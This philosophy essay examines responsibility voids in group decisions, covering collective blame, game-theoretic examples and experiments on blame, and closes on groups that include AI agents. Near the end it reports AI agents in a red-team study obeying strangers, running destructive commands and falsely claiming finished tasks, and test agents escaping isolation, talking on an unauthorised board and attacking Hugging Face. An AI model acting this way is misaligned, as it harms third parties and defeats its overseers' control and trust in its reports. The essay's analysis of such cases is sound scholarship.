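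Taking a reckless risk deserves blame even if no one is harmed, so people can still be blamed for the risks they took when there is a responsibility void. If several people fire guns into a dark wood and a walker is hurt, we can blame each of them for firing without first settling who is responsible for the injury.

A risk can call for more care when people act as a group. The legal scholar Erin Miller (2021), in *With group power comes great (individual) responsibility*, gives the example of replacement car parts. A driver who buys one part can ignore a one-in-a-million chance that it will fail dangerously, but a manufacturer that buys a million can't, because the chance that at least one will fail is about 63 per cent. An engineer at the manufacturer who ignores the risk, as she could for her own car, is careless even if so many colleagues share the decision that no one is responsible for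 the resulting accident.

People also deserve blame for what they are willing to do. Under guaranteed prevention, if 90 members of a committee of 100 vote for something cruel, none of them is to blame. But if only three had voted for it and the motion had failed, those three would still deserve blame, and their conduct is no better when 87 others vote with them.

A person's carelessness may show only in what they fail to notice. Miller describes a young bus passenger who stays seated while an elderly passenger struggles to stand. If she never noticed, that may show how little she cares about other people, unless an explosion outside the window distracted her. Similarly, an expert on the farm policy committee who merely guessed whether the country needed more food would be at fault for guessing, even if no other ballot would have been safer.

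Someone can deserve only a little blame for a fault that leads to great harm. Miller imagines a dozen pilots who bomb an enemy town in a just war. The planners expected each plane to carry a third of its full load, but because of a typing error in an order, they all carried full loads. The officer who should have checked the order had fallen ill. The pilots had standing orders to drop all their bombs, fog hid the damage, and the enemy had jammed their radios. Thousands of civilians died. The typist may have been careless, but a typing error seems a very small fault compared with the destruction of a town. Miller suggests that in most such cases we should look for the missing blame further back, among the people who organised the work.

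### Caretaker responsibility

Miller compares groups to children and dangerous dogs, which can do harm but can't take adequate care by themselves. Parents and owners must therefore train and restrain them. In her view, members with the knowledge and authority to shape a group's rules have a similar duty, which she calls caretaker responsibility. They must do as much as we can reasonably expect of someone in their position to ensure that the group takes moral concerns into account.

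Her main example is a car company considering a cheaper ignition switch. One of three engineers thinks the switch is unsafe, another thinks it is safe but has doubts, and the senior engineer insists it is safe. Under company policy, they vote on a single recommendation, and the senior engineer writes the only report. A design executive relies on the report when she assures the board that the switch is safe. The board, which must defer to her, approves the switch by nine votes to one. It later triples production because the model is likely to be popular. Doubts spread among the staff but never reach the board, and six drivers die.

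Each person in this story decided only part of the matter. Miller still blames the senior engineer for not reconsidering when his colleagues had doubts, and the other engineers if they did not raise their doubts outside the formal process. Her caretakers are the people who set up that process or knowingly kept it. The process required only three reviewers, left dissent out of the report, allowed no appeal, and separated the decision about safety from the decision about how many cars to make.

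Caretaker responsibility depends on a person's position, so not everyone in the company has it. A clerk in the mailroom knows nothing about the switch, and a cleaner who overhears the board can't change its decision. Miller also imagines an engineer called Heroic, who votes against the switch, pleads with her superiors, writes to the board and publishes a warning. The company demotes her for this. If we blame the company and pass the blame on to all its members, Heroic gets some of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Collective Responsibility* describes a similar complaint about fairness as one of the two main objections to holding groups responsible.

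In the hiring committee, the caretaker might be the department head who chose the rule. If honest voting was the only acceptable course, none of the three members is responsible for the invitation. But the head could still have told the chair to reopen the discussion whenever every ballot amounted to a rejection. If she knew about the problem and did nothing, she is at fault. On Miller's account, she is also responsible for the bad appointment if it was a predictable result of the rule. The void then existed only because we had left her out of the game form.

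### Who is responsible for adopting the procedure?

Groups often adopt their procedures collectively, so this solution may lead to a regress. Suppose seven directors voted unanimously for the car company's safety process. Each can say that her vote made no difference. We could blame whoever designed the board's voting rule, but the shareholders may have adopted that rule by a vote too.

The seriousness of the regress depends partly on the test of responsibility. Under avoidance potential, a director who voted for the process is responsible for its adoption if it was reasonable to expect her to vote against it, so the regress usually stops at once. Under guaranteed prevention, no director is responsible, and we have to look further back. Shi proved that looking back eventually finds someone responsible when people choose in turn, but the proof doesn't cover founders who all vote at the same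 time.

A better answer is that each caretaker has duties she can carry out alone. A director can't guarantee that the board will change a bad process, but she can ask how it handles dissent, propose an appeal and put her objection on record. If she does none of this, she is at fault, no matter how the process came to exist. Miller reasons similarly about sunbathers who watch a swimmer drown when a human chain would have saved him, but no one organises it. Each may have been ready to join a chain, but each also had a duty to try to start one.

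The drawback of this answer is that the blame is for not trying. If one director's objection would have changed nothing, she is to blame for her silence, but it is much less clear that she is to blame for the six deaths. So seven people may be at fault even though no one is responsible for the harm.

The people now in charge are at fault if they keep a procedure they know to be dangerous, so an inquiry doesn't have to go back to the founders. Miller allows that the first plane crash from some unexpected combination of causes may be excusable. If another plane crashes for the same reason, someone has probably been careless. A blameless void is therefore unlikely to recur in a well-run organisation. But a first failure could still be blameless if no one could reasonably have foreseen it and careful people had chosen the procedure for good reasons. Miller claims only that individuals are to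 blame in most cases, and the argument doesn't support more than that.

### Harms with no fault at any stage

Ines and Tom's missed meeting isn't quite a blameless harm, because they could have agreed on a place beforehand. In a purer case, the people involved would have had no chance to agree. For example, two canoeists travelling in opposite directions on a remote river might meet at a blind bend, where each has a second to steer towards the east or west bank. Both steer east, they collide, and one breaks an arm.

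Neither canoeist had a safer option, so the injury is a void under all three tests. If both were going at a sensible speed, no one manages the river, and no earlier accident had given anyone a reason to propose a rule, then no one was at fault earlier either. Several people's choices can therefore result in a blameless harm.

Braham and van Hees cite Bowles's Indian share-cropping case to warn against treating coordination failures in general as blameless harms of little concern. The warning combines the question of how bad the harm is with the separate question of whether anyone is to blame for it.

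Suppose two sharecroppers each harvest two sacks of grain with their usual method. If both switch to a better one, each harvests four, but a farmer who switches alone harvests nothing. A farmer who thinks the other will switch with probability p can expect 4p sacks from switching, which is more than two only if p is more than 1/2. If an empty harvest means hunger, p would have to be much higher to justify the risk. Two cautious farmers may therefore stay poor for years although neither has done anything wrong.

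The harm is grave, and the farmers are not to blame for it. But a landlord might be to blame if they understood the problem and could easily have promised to cover the losses of any farmer who switched alone. The longer such a failure lasts, the less likely it is that everyone who could end it has a good excuse.

### When better people produce a worse result

A group's bad conduct does not prove that its members have bad motives. In *The Samaritan's Curse*, the economist Kaushik Basu (2020) constructs a game in which the members' motives improve but the person they want to help ends up worse off. Two rich players each choose A, B or C, and a poor bystander has no choice. Each cell gives the earnings in dollars of player 1, player 2 and the bystander, in that order.

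| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 102, 102, 20 | 80, 120, 4 | 108, 108, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 120, 80, 4 | 104, 104, 6 | 80, 102, 10 |
| Player 1 chooses C | 108, 108, 0 | 102, 80, 10 | 106, 106, 4 |

At first the players care only about their own earnings. A player's best reply to A is B, which earns her 120. Her best reply to B is also B, and her best reply to C is A. So the only Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only her own choice, is for both to choose B. The bystander then gets $6.

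Then a good Samaritan persuades the players to value the bystander's earnings as much as their own. Each now adds the bystander's dollars to hers.

| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B | Player 2 chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 122, 122 | 84, 124 | 108, 108 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 124, 84 | 110, 110 | 90, 112 |
| Player 1 chooses C | 108, 108 | 112, 90 | 110, 110 |

The best reply to A is still B, but the best reply to either B or C is now C. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose C, and the bystander gets $4 instead of $6. Both would prefer the outcome where they both choose A, which would give the bystander $20, but neither can achieve it alone.

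Basu supposes that an outcome is good only if the bystander gets more than $15, and concludes that neither player is responsible for the bad outcome. Avoidance potential complicates this verdict. The outcome is good only if both players choose A, so a player who chooses A can never contribute to a bad one. Each player therefore had a safer option, and is responsible if it was reasonable to expect her to take it. That expectation was probably unreasonable, because if she chooses A and the other player chooses C, the bystander gets nothing.

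The result also depends on how much the players care about the bystander. If they valued each of the bystander's dollars at $1.20 of their own, choosing A in reply to A would be worth 102 + 24 = 126, and choosing B only 120 + 4.8 = 124.8. Both choosing A would then be an equilibrium, as would both choosing C. Although the Samaritan's lesson hurts the bystander, it raises each player's own earnings from 104 to 106 and the total for all three from 214 to 216, so someone who cared only about the total would consider it an improvement.

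Basu therefore considers players who all want to maximise the total. The best outcome is then always an equilibrium, but there may be other equilibria. In his second example, ten players each choose a whole number from 1 to 10 without talking. If they all choose the same number, each earns $100, or $99 if the number is 2. Otherwise they earn nothing. A bystander gets $11 if they all choose 2, nothing if they all choose 9, and $1 in every other case.

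Selfish players will probably choose 2, because it stands out as the only number with a different payment. The players then earn $990 and the bystander earns $11, for a total of $1,001. Every matching choice gives this total except 9, which gives $1,000. So if the players instead care only about the total, 9 stands out. If they all choose it for that reason, the bystander's earnings fall from $11 to nothing. Basu admits that it is hard to predict what people will find salient. Players who care about the total can also see the bystander's $11, and some might pick 2 because of it.

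Basu chose the payoffs to produce these results, and he leaves open how common such situations are. He also recognises that real players could do things his game excludes, such as proposing that they both choose A. A player who could easily have proposed this but didn't would be at fault in the same way as the silent sunbathers.

### Loopholes and misfortunes

Braham and van Hees compare a void to a "loophole in our morality". We hold people responsible partly to influence what they do next, and a void leaves no one to influence. Basu replies that we must sometimes treat a harm done by a group like an earthquake or a meteor strike. We can regret it without finding anyone to blame, although he thinks it would be wrong to resign ourselves to every such harm.

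Da Silva surveys several positions between these two, although he writes about "gaps", his broader term for shortfalls in responsibility. Many philosophers think gaps are bad because they leave victims without an explanation, an apology or compensation, and some define them as bad. Da Silva adds two possibilities that other writers rarely discuss. A gap may be morally neutral in itself, a mere mismatch between theory and intuition, or it may be bad in one respect but not overall.

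John Danaher even argues that some responsibility gaps are desirable. In tragic choices, even the right action does serious harm. He thinks handing such a choice to someone or something else can be worthwhile because it can spare people anguish, even if no one is then responsible for the harm. His arguments mainly concern machines and would be harder to extend to a committee, whose members still have to make the choice.

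According to Johannes Himmelreich, whose definition Da Silva finds plausible, a gap requires more than a void. Something with at least minimal agency must have done the harm, and a human being who did the same thing would have been responsible for it. This helps distinguish loopholes from misfortunes. If one person had steered the two canoes into each other, she would have been responsible, but no agent of any kind steered both, so the collision is a void but not a gap. A company's approval of a dangerous switch is a much better candidate for a gap.

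A void after a pure accident deprives the victim of very little, since no one owed her an apology anyway. A void matters more when an institution could do the same harm again, because no one may feel any pressure to change the institution. But such institutions usually have people who oversee them, and those people are to blame if they know about the problem and ignore it. The complaint about loopholes is therefore strongest where a procedure is dangerous, no one has noticed the danger, and no one has the job of checking for it.

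### What remains when no one is to blame

Some philosophers distinguish being open to blame from having to answer for what one did. A committee member may owe the victims an account of her vote even if it shows she did nothing wrong. Da Silva reports the suggestion that such explanations can resolve some apparent gaps, but doubts they are enough where victims need redress.

Collins distinguishes three kinds of collective in setting out what we can assign to groups. Diffuse collectives have members with neither a shared goal nor a shared procedure. Teleological collectives have members who respond to one another in pursuing a shared goal. Agential collectives have a procedure for making decisions as a group. Her main example is the Great Pacific Garbage Patch, a vast area of floating plastic far from any country's coast.

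| Kind of collective | Did it cause the harm? | Can we blame it? | Can it have a duty to act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse, such as everyone who uses plastic | Possibly | No | No |
| Teleological, such as the plastics lobby | Possibly | Probably not | No |
| Agential, such as a drinks company | Possibly | Yes, if it had the relevant bad will and produced the harm | Yes, if it is able to act and there is a good reason why it should |

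In the first column, Collins relies on the view that a cause is whatever makes the difference. A pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson target because the target is red, since any other shade of red would have had the same effect. Similarly, if Coca-Cola had made no bottles, another company's bottles would have reached the sea instead. Collins concludes that plastic users caused the patch as a group, but that none of them caused it individually. The NESS test may well give a different answer, because one company's plastic can be a necessary part of a set of plastic that was enough to produce the patch.

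The other two columns depend on whether the group can make a decision of its own. The plastics lobby can't, but Collins thinks we can blame each lobbyist for joining a group that does harm and for encouraging others to join.

Some philosophers would blame more groups than this. Knudsen's *A Pluralist Approach to Joint Responsibility* (2023) argues that we sometimes rightly blame groups that lack one or more of the capacities of a full agent. Björnsson's *Collective responsibility and collective obligations without collective moral agents* points out that people blame their divorced parents for not staying on reasonable terms, and think the two had an obligation that neither could have met alone. The example is persuasive because there are only two parents and each could have made an effort. It is much less natural to blame everyone who has ever bought a plastic bottle for failing to meet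 a joint obligation.

The political theorist Iris Marion Young proposed a kind of responsibility that doesn't depend on blame. In her analysis of sweatshops, as Collins describes it, each company in the supply chain for cheap clothing works under competitive pressure and seems to deserve little or no blame for the conditions. Young argued that people who take part in the processes that produce such an injustice share a forward-looking responsibility to work together to change those processes, even if they have done nothing wrong.

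It isn't obvious who has this duty. Collins denies that an unorganised group can have it, because the group has no way to consider a duty and decide to act on it. The duties belong to its members, though what each member should do may depend on what the others do. One of those duties may be to organise. If the clothing companies set up a body that could make decisions for all of them, that body could have duties of its own. A review of Collins's book *Group Duties* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes an intermediate stage, in which people who share a goal can already ask what they should do together, while people without one don't have to think of their actions that way.

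### Liability without blame

Victims may need compensation more than they need someone to blame, and the law can provide it in several ways. Under strict liability, a person or company must pay for a harm even if they took every reasonable precaution. Vicarious liability makes one party pay for what another did, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake. Under joint and several liability, the victim can claim the whole sum from any one of the parties liable for the harm. Someone who fished the polluted river for a living could claim everything from one factory, which may then have to recover the other factory's share.

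Miller accepts this kind of liability although she denies that groups bear moral responsibility. A babysitter may have to clean up a mess he did not cause, and insurers pay for collisions that are not the fault of any of their employees. She thinks the case for making companies pay is often especially strong because they can afford it.

Da Silva doubts that liability removes the underlying problem. Liability places burdens on people who may not be morally responsible, and treating them as if they were responsible may not satisfy victims who want to know who was. A new chief executive can apologise for a disaster that happened before she joined, but it is unclear whether this is the apology the victims are owed. Some philosophers think a person can "take" responsibility after the event and accept its consequences. But according to Da Silva, David Enoch, one of the main defenders of this idea,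 denies that anyone can choose to take on blame.

A new rule can at least make blame possible the next time. Basu imagines a village of 100 people with two ponds, X and Y. Everyone must throw their garbage into one of them, and the fish in a pond survive only if fewer than two people use it. Half the villagers use each pond, so all the fish die, and no villager can save any fish by switching ponds. If a law then bans garbage in pond X, everyone uses Y and the fish in X live.

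Basu argues that using X will then come to seem wrong, although before the law it was no worse than using Y. He calls this "conferred morality" and compares it to paying income tax, which is a moral duty only because the law requires it. He admits that not every law becomes morally binding in this way, and that one invented for a single awkward situation probably won't. But the ban also changes the villagers' options in a simpler way. If two people break it and kill the fish in X, each of them could have used Y, where there were no fish left to kill.

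## What experiments show about blame and conduct in groups

Part of the case against voids depends on claims that people behave worse when no one's choice is decisive, and that observers blame the members of a group less, or differently, for a shared decision. Economists have tested these claims in experiments where students made decisions involving real money and, in one experiment, live mice.

### Conduct when no one is decisive

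In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020) offered students €10 to agree to the killing of a mouse. In one condition, 124 students decided alone, each about one mouse. In the other, 128 students decided simultaneously in groups of eight, each group about eight mice. Everyone who agreed got €10, and if even one member of a group agreed, all eight mice died. The mice were healthy, and the students learned only afterwards that the animals came from laboratories that had bred them but couldn't use them and would otherwise have gassed them.

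Of the students who decided alone, 46.0 per cent agreed to the killing of mice, compared with 58.6 per cent of those in groups. If groups made no difference, a gap this large would occur about one time in 25. The mice were killed in all 16 groups.

Falk and colleagues explain the gap with a model. Suppose the death of the mice is c times as bad for a student as gaining €10 is good, and she thinks her refusal would save them with probability p. If we count the €10 as worth 1 to her, refusing loses her 1 and gains her p × c on average, so she takes the money if c is at most 1/p. If she decides alone, p is 1, and only students with a c of 1 or less take the money. If p is 0.1, everyone with a c of up to 10 takes it. Each person who might take the money also lowers p for the others, which makes more of them willing to take it.

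The students' beliefs fit this account. After choosing, group members estimated the chance that the other seven had all refused, and those who gave lower estimates were much more likely to have taken the money. But 17.9 per cent of those who were certain that their refusal would change nothing refused anyway.

A second experiment, with 481 students, replaced the mice with a charity for children with cancer. A student who decided alone could take €10 or let the charity have €15. In a group of eight, the charity received €120 only if all eight gave up their €10. Of the students who decided alone, 39.7 per cent took the money, compared with 58.3 per cent of those in groups that decided all at once. When the students unexpectedly had to choose again, the share rose by 12.5 percentage points in the groups but hardly changed among those who decided alone. Outsiders who were paid for accurate guesses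 gave about the same odds as the group members did that one member's choice would decide the outcome, so the members don't seem to have invented low odds as an excuse.

In 30 further groups, the members chose in turn, knowing how many before them had taken the money. By contrast, 43.3 per cent of those who went first took it, which is not significantly more than among students who decided alone. The comparison is rough because only 30 people went first, and in the second round the share was 76.7 per cent. Choosing in turn removes some voids in theory, but it did little for the charity, as only two of the 30 donations survived in either round.

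The groups lost all their mice partly because the rule required all eight members to refuse. If 54 per cent of group members had refused, as people did alone, all eight would have refused in fewer than one group in 100. But the groups had eight mice at stake, which should have made refusing more attractive. Falk and colleagues estimate from their model that only 8.9 per cent of students would agree to kill eight mice if they decided alone. At that rate, nearly half the groups would have spared them. Nobody faced that choice, so it remains uncertain how much of the loss came from worse conduct.

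### Whom the losers punish

*Pivotality and responsibility attribution in sequential voting* (Bartling, Fischbacher and Schudy, 2015) reports an experiment on blame with 144 students in Zurich. Each group had three voters and three receivers. The voters chose between an equal split, with five points for everyone, and an unequal one, with nine points for each voter and one for each receiver. They voted publicly, one after another, and the majority won. One randomly chosen receiver could then give up a point to take up to seven points in total from the voters. Every receiver decided in advance what to do after each of the eight possible sequences of votes.

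The table shows the average number of points that receivers took after the four sequences that led to the unequal split. The last column applies Naumov and Tao's test.

| Votes, in order | From voter 1 | From voter 2 | From voter 3 | Responsible under guaranteed prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal, unequal, unequal | 1.50 | 1.85 | 0.86 | No one |
| Unequal, unequal, equal | 1.86 | 1.92 | 0.26 | No one |
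| Unequal, equal, unequal | 1.68 | 0.07 | 2.39 | Voter 3 |
| Equal, unequal, unequal | 0.11 | 1.83 | 2.33 | Voters 2 and 3 |

The second vote for the unequal split decides the outcome. On average, receivers took 2.12 points from the voter who cast it, 1.72 from the first supporter, and 0.86 from a third supporter, whose vote could not change the outcome. Bartling and colleagues conclude that people blame the deciding voter most. But the difference between the first and second supporters is clear only when the second voted last. When the first two voters both chose the unequal split, receivers took about the same number of points from each.

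Receivers also punished voters who tried to get the unequal split and failed. A lone supporter lost about 1.4 points if the outcome was still undecided when she voted, and 0.92 if the other two had already chosen the equal split. This suggests that receivers punished voters partly for the vote itself, regardless of the outcome.

Some voters seem to have anticipated blame and tried to avoid it. Of the 72 voters, 43 always chose the unequal split when they voted last and their vote was decisive. But nine of these 43 voted for equality when they went second after an unequal vote, apparently hoping that the last voter would choose the unequal split and take the blame. On average, this left the second voter with 7.75 points instead of 7.10. Bartling and Fischbacher had found earlier that people can also shift blame by handing an unpopular decision to someone else. Naumov and Tao's dean, who passes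 a decision to a committee, would probably escape more blame in practice than their definition allows.

Each row adds up to between 4.0 and 4.3 points, so receivers punished the voters about as heavily in the two voids as in the other two cases. The experiment shows how people divide blame within a group, but it had no treatment in which one person decided alone, so it can't show whether a group member gets less blame than a lone decision-maker would.

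### Later experiments

In *Blame and praise* (2024), Bhatia, Fischbacher and colleagues enlarged the game to five voters and five recipients. When recipients could only punish, they took an average of 1.52 points from the voter who settled an unfair result, 1.18 from the first to vote for it and 0.99 from the second. When they could only reward, they divided credit for fair results in much the same way. But when they could do both, they no longer singled out the deciding voter. Recipients also differed widely. Some hardly punished anyone, others mainly punished the deciding voter, and a third group punished everyone who had voted for the unfair split.

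Kraus (2026), in *Responsibility Attribution Under Institutional Variation*, found a different ranking among 270 participants in Hamburg. After unequal results, receivers took an average of 2.30 points from the first person to choose the unequal split and 1.82 from the deciding voter. Being decisive still added about 0.95 points after Kraus controlled for the other motives. She ran the sessions in 2020 and had not registered her hypotheses in advance.

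Kraus had changed several parts of the design. In every group she preselected either the equal or the unequal split, which counted as a voter's choice if the voter did nothing. In about half the groups, the participants with better school-leaving grades became the voters. The grades made no significant difference, and the effect of which split was preselected disappeared when she controlled for other motives. Her participants also played six rounds and reacted to votes that people had actually cast, whereas Bartling and colleagues asked for a plan covering every possible sequence of votes. The preselection, the repeated rounds and the reactions to actual votes applied to all her groups, so any of them may explain the new ranking, but the experiment can't show which.

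Her figures also give some support to the idea that shared responsibility dilutes blame. When all three voters chose the unequal split, receivers took about 3.2 points from them in total, compared with 4.1 to 4.8 after the other unequal results. The Zurich experiment showed no such drop.

Other experiments suggest that a person's role matters as much as the order of votes. In *Responsibility Attribution for Collective Decision Makers*, by Duch and colleagues, decision-makers had different numbers of votes, and recipients mainly punished the one who made the proposal and had the most votes. According to Kraus, having a veto did not reliably lead to punishment. In *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020), participants considered a disastrous oil spill in which one company had made the decisions about a faulty rig and another had installed it, and they judged the company that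 made the decisions more responsible.

### Which test comes closest

Bhatia and colleagues compared how well different criteria predicted punishment and reward. How a person voted was the best predictor, but it explained less than a fifth of the variation. The second best was whether the result was still open when she voted, followed by formal measures of responsibility from economics. One of these measures, by Engl, scores a voter by the probability that the opposite vote would have changed the result, so anyone who could have guaranteed a fair result gets the top score. Being the first or the deciding voter was among the weakest predictors.

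None of these criteria exactly matches any of the three tests of avoidability, but comparing them is still informative. Under avoidance potential, everyone who voted for the unequal split is responsible, including the late third voter in Zurich, because her vote and either of the earlier ones were enough to pass it. Under weak dominance, if extended to votes cast in turn, she is not responsible, since neither of her options could have avoided the result. Receivers punished her about half as much as the first supporter, which falls between these two verdicts.

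Guaranteed prevention fits these results worst. By that standard, no one is responsible in the first two rows of the table, yet receivers took nearly two points from each of the voters who decided the outcome. It would also make anyone with a veto responsible, but receivers did not reliably punish veto holders. Ordinary judgements are therefore closest to avoidance potential, with less blame for votes that can no longer change the outcome.

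That conclusion applies only to votes where the harmful option was also the selfish one. A vote for the unequal split reveals greed, and receivers may have punished it. These experiments don't show how people would judge the cases that philosophers dispute most, such as a committee that votes honestly on separate criteria or two friends who miss each other.

### Do voids weaken the motive to prevent harm?

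How people assign blame doesn't settle who deserves it. Receivers may be unfair to someone who merely had to vote first, and the number of students who took €10 doesn't show whether they should have. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the Enron finance chief who went to prison for helping to hide the energy company's losses. He said that Enron would have found another finance chief if he had refused, but that this didn't excuse him.

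The argument that voids are loopholes predicts that people will do less to prevent a harm when no one will be responsible for it. The mouse experiment seems to support this prediction, since more people agreed to kill in the groups than alone. The deaths in the groups were voids by Naumov's test, because no member could guarantee that the mice lived. Falk and colleagues advise organisations to attribute responsibility to individual members.

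But their experiments don't test that advice. The students in the mouse experiment collected their money in sealed envelopes, so nobody could blame anyone in either condition. The conditions differed in the chance that refusing would save any mice. A student could have thought herself fully responsible for the deaths and still taken the money because she expected the mice to die anyway.

Research on bystanders is a further reason for doubt. Since the work of Latané and Darley in the 1960s, psychologists have found that people are often less likely to help in an emergency when others are present. Each bystander could usually secure help by acting alone, so there is no void under guaranteed prevention even if the victim gets no help. Giving everyone the power to prevent a harm evidently doesn't ensure that someone will use it.

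In the voting experiments, by contrast, people who supported the unequal split could expect to lose points even when the result was formally a void, because everyone could see how they had voted. Visible votes may therefore deter harm more than a procedure without voids does. But they can also lead people to leave the last voter to take the blame, as the nine voters in Zurich did.

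## Groups that include AI agents

The committees and companies discussed so far consist of people who meet the agency condition for responsibility, but an AI system may not meet it. If the procedure gives the decisive choice to an AI system that doesn't, there can be a responsibility void, even though a human in the same position would have been responsible.

In the salsa team example, Ann's costume must match at least one of the men's. If she chooses last, only she is responsible for a mismatch. Suppose instead that a program chooses last for Ann and picks the one colour neither man is wearing. Bob and Charles could not have guaranteed a match, so neither is responsible under guaranteed prevention. If they thought the program equally likely to pick any colour, they also had no safer choice, so neither is responsible under avoidance potential. The program itself may be unable to bear responsibility.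 If the program picks first, either man can match it, and both are responsible if neither does.

Responsibility also depends on how many of the group's members are AI systems. In a majority vote among two people and one AI system, at least one person must have voted for the result. Under avoidance potential, that person is responsible if it was reasonable to expect her to vote the other way. With two AI systems and one person, the systems can outvote her, in which case no person voted for the result. Similarly, peer oversight makes at least k people responsible for every harm only if all k controllers are people.

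In these cases, no member of the group is responsible for the harm. But someone usually chose to give the program its role in the decision procedure and, like Miller's caretakers, may be responsible for that choice.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) discusses an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then does harm. The paper treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies assign when doing so is useful, and compares the agent to a ship. When a ship's owner is out of reach, a court can seize the ship and sell it to pay a claim. A court could likewise seize the agent's money or software.

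This might compensate the victims. The dead owner may be morally responsible if they built a system to run indefinitely and did not arrange for anyone to oversee it.

### The Accountability Incompleteness Theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, a preprint from April, claim that sufficiently autonomous AI agents can make it impossible to allocate responsibility properly. They divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares and require the shares to satisfy four axioms:

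- Attributability: only those whose actions affected the probability of the outcome can have a share.
- Foreseeability Bound: no one's share can exceed the probability of the outcome given their own action and what they knew.
- Non-Vacuity: at least one share reaches a fixed minimum.
- Completeness: the shares add up to 1.

According to the "Accountability Incompleteness Theorem", no division of responsibility can satisfy all four axioms if the group contains a feedback loop of people and sufficiently autonomous AI agents. In one example, a diagnostic model sends its findings to a program that recommends treatments. A physician reviews the recommendations, and her updates go back to the diagnostic model.

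For this purpose, an agent's autonomy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One measures how often the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The diagnostic model scores 0.30 and 0.85, which gives 0.255. The treatment program scores 0.25 and 0.70, which gives 0.175. The theorem uses the lowest autonomy in the loop, written Λ, which is 0.175 here.

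The threshold is 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of members in the smallest such loop. For a loop of three, it is 2/3. The first step of the proof is the claim that no member of the loop can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. Since only members of the loop affected the outcome, the shares add up to at most n(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 when Λ is above the threshold.

The table applies this limit to loops of three. Tibebu and Shemtaga chose the autonomy values as illustrations and did not measure them in real systems.

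| Example | Λ | Upper limit on the sum of the shares | Minimum left unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | 0.175 | 2.475 | 0 |
| Trading firm | 0.621 | 1.137 | 0 |
| Trading firm with more autonomous agents | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| Complete autonomy | 1.000 | 0 | 1 |

### How much follows from two axioms

The contradiction follows from the Foreseeability Bound and Completeness alone. If the caps on the shares add up to less than 1, the shares can't add up to 1. This also applies to groups without AI agents. Before Ines and Tom missed each other, each thought there was a 0.3 chance that they would. If those beliefs measure what they could foresee, their shares can add up to at most 0.6.

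If a person's share of responsibility is capped at the probability of harm they could foresee, a void can arise even when only one person acts. Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger, who dies. He could foresee a 1/6 chance of death, so his share can't exceed 1/6, and no one is responsible for the other 5/6. This is a good reason to reject the cap. The odds may affect how reckless he was, but he is still responsible for the death.

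The other two axioms add very little. Tibebu and Shemtaga note that Non-Vacuity plays no part in the contradiction. They use Attributability to exclude outsiders, but they also assume that someone who has no effect on an outcome can't foresee it, so an outsider's cap is already zero without the axiom.

The theory of autonomy adds a reason to expect low caps, since independent agents are hard to predict. That is plausible, but someone who can't predict what an agent will do may still be able to foresee harm. A firm that knows its trading program loses money on nine days out of ten can foresee a loss with 90 per cent probability, even if it can't predict any single trade. One of the bounds in the preprint's appendix starts from the overall probability of the outcome, which may be high. So the claim that no one can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ doesn't hold in general.

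The threshold is also less sharp than Tibebu and Shemtaga claim. They say a division satisfying all four axioms always exists below it, but their proof assumes that the caps add up to at least 1. The earlier argument gives only an upper limit on each cap, so the true caps could be much lower. They also say groups without a feedback loop between people and AI agents are always governable, but Ines and Tom had no such loop, and the axioms still conflict in their case.

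Even where the theorem applies, the result is usually a shortfall in responsibility rather than a void. In the trading firm with more autonomous agents, the limit still allows the members to bear 90 per cent of the responsibility between them. The shortfall also depends on requiring the shares to add up to the whole, which is doubtful for moral responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga support this requirement by citing joint and several liability, but that rule makes each of two polluters liable for the full sum, so their liabilities add up to twice the damage.

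Tibebu and Shemtaga also simulated 3,000 synthetic groups, each with five people, five AI agents, and random autonomy values and connections. No group below the threshold had a shortfall, and every group above it did, except those without the required loop. This result was guaranteed because the program calculates the shortfall as 1 − n(1 − Λ), which is positive exactly when Λ is greater than 1 − 1/n. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that the simulations test only the model's internal consistency. The simulations can therefore reveal a programming error, but they can't confirm that the axioms are right, that foresight falls as autonomy rises, or that any real system is near the threshold.

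### Owners, providers and strangers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in which twenty researchers tried to make AI agents fail. The agents had email accounts, memory that lasted between conversations, and permission to run commands on their own virtual machines. Some obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information or carried out destructive commands. Several reported that they had completed a task when they had not.

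In the study's terms, an agent's owner is whoever sets it up and controls its permissions, and its provider is the company that supplies the underlying model. Everyone else who deals with the agent is a non-owner. The provider shapes what the agent does through training, and the owner does so through instructions and permissions.

Suppose a non-owner asks an agent to delete someone's files and the agent does so. The non-owner made the request, the owner gave the agent the power to delete files, and the provider trained a model that didn't check who was asking. Each may have had a reasonable way to avoid contributing to the deletion, and their responsibility may also be fragmented.

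Shapira and colleagues call questions of accountability unresolved, which is a weaker claim than that no one is responsible. They make no claims about whether the agents are moral agents, and use "responsibility" to mean the accountability of people and institutions. In their experiment, people also started most of the agents' actions. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the problem of many hands than for responsibility voids.

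### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents when they escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the findings. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, and no one told them to attack Hugging Face.

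The agents didn't set up the test, so a game form that contains only the agents leaves out whoever did. It makes the case look like a very large responsibility void, because hundreds of agents took part, many of them probably made no difference to the result, and perhaps none of them can bear responsibility.

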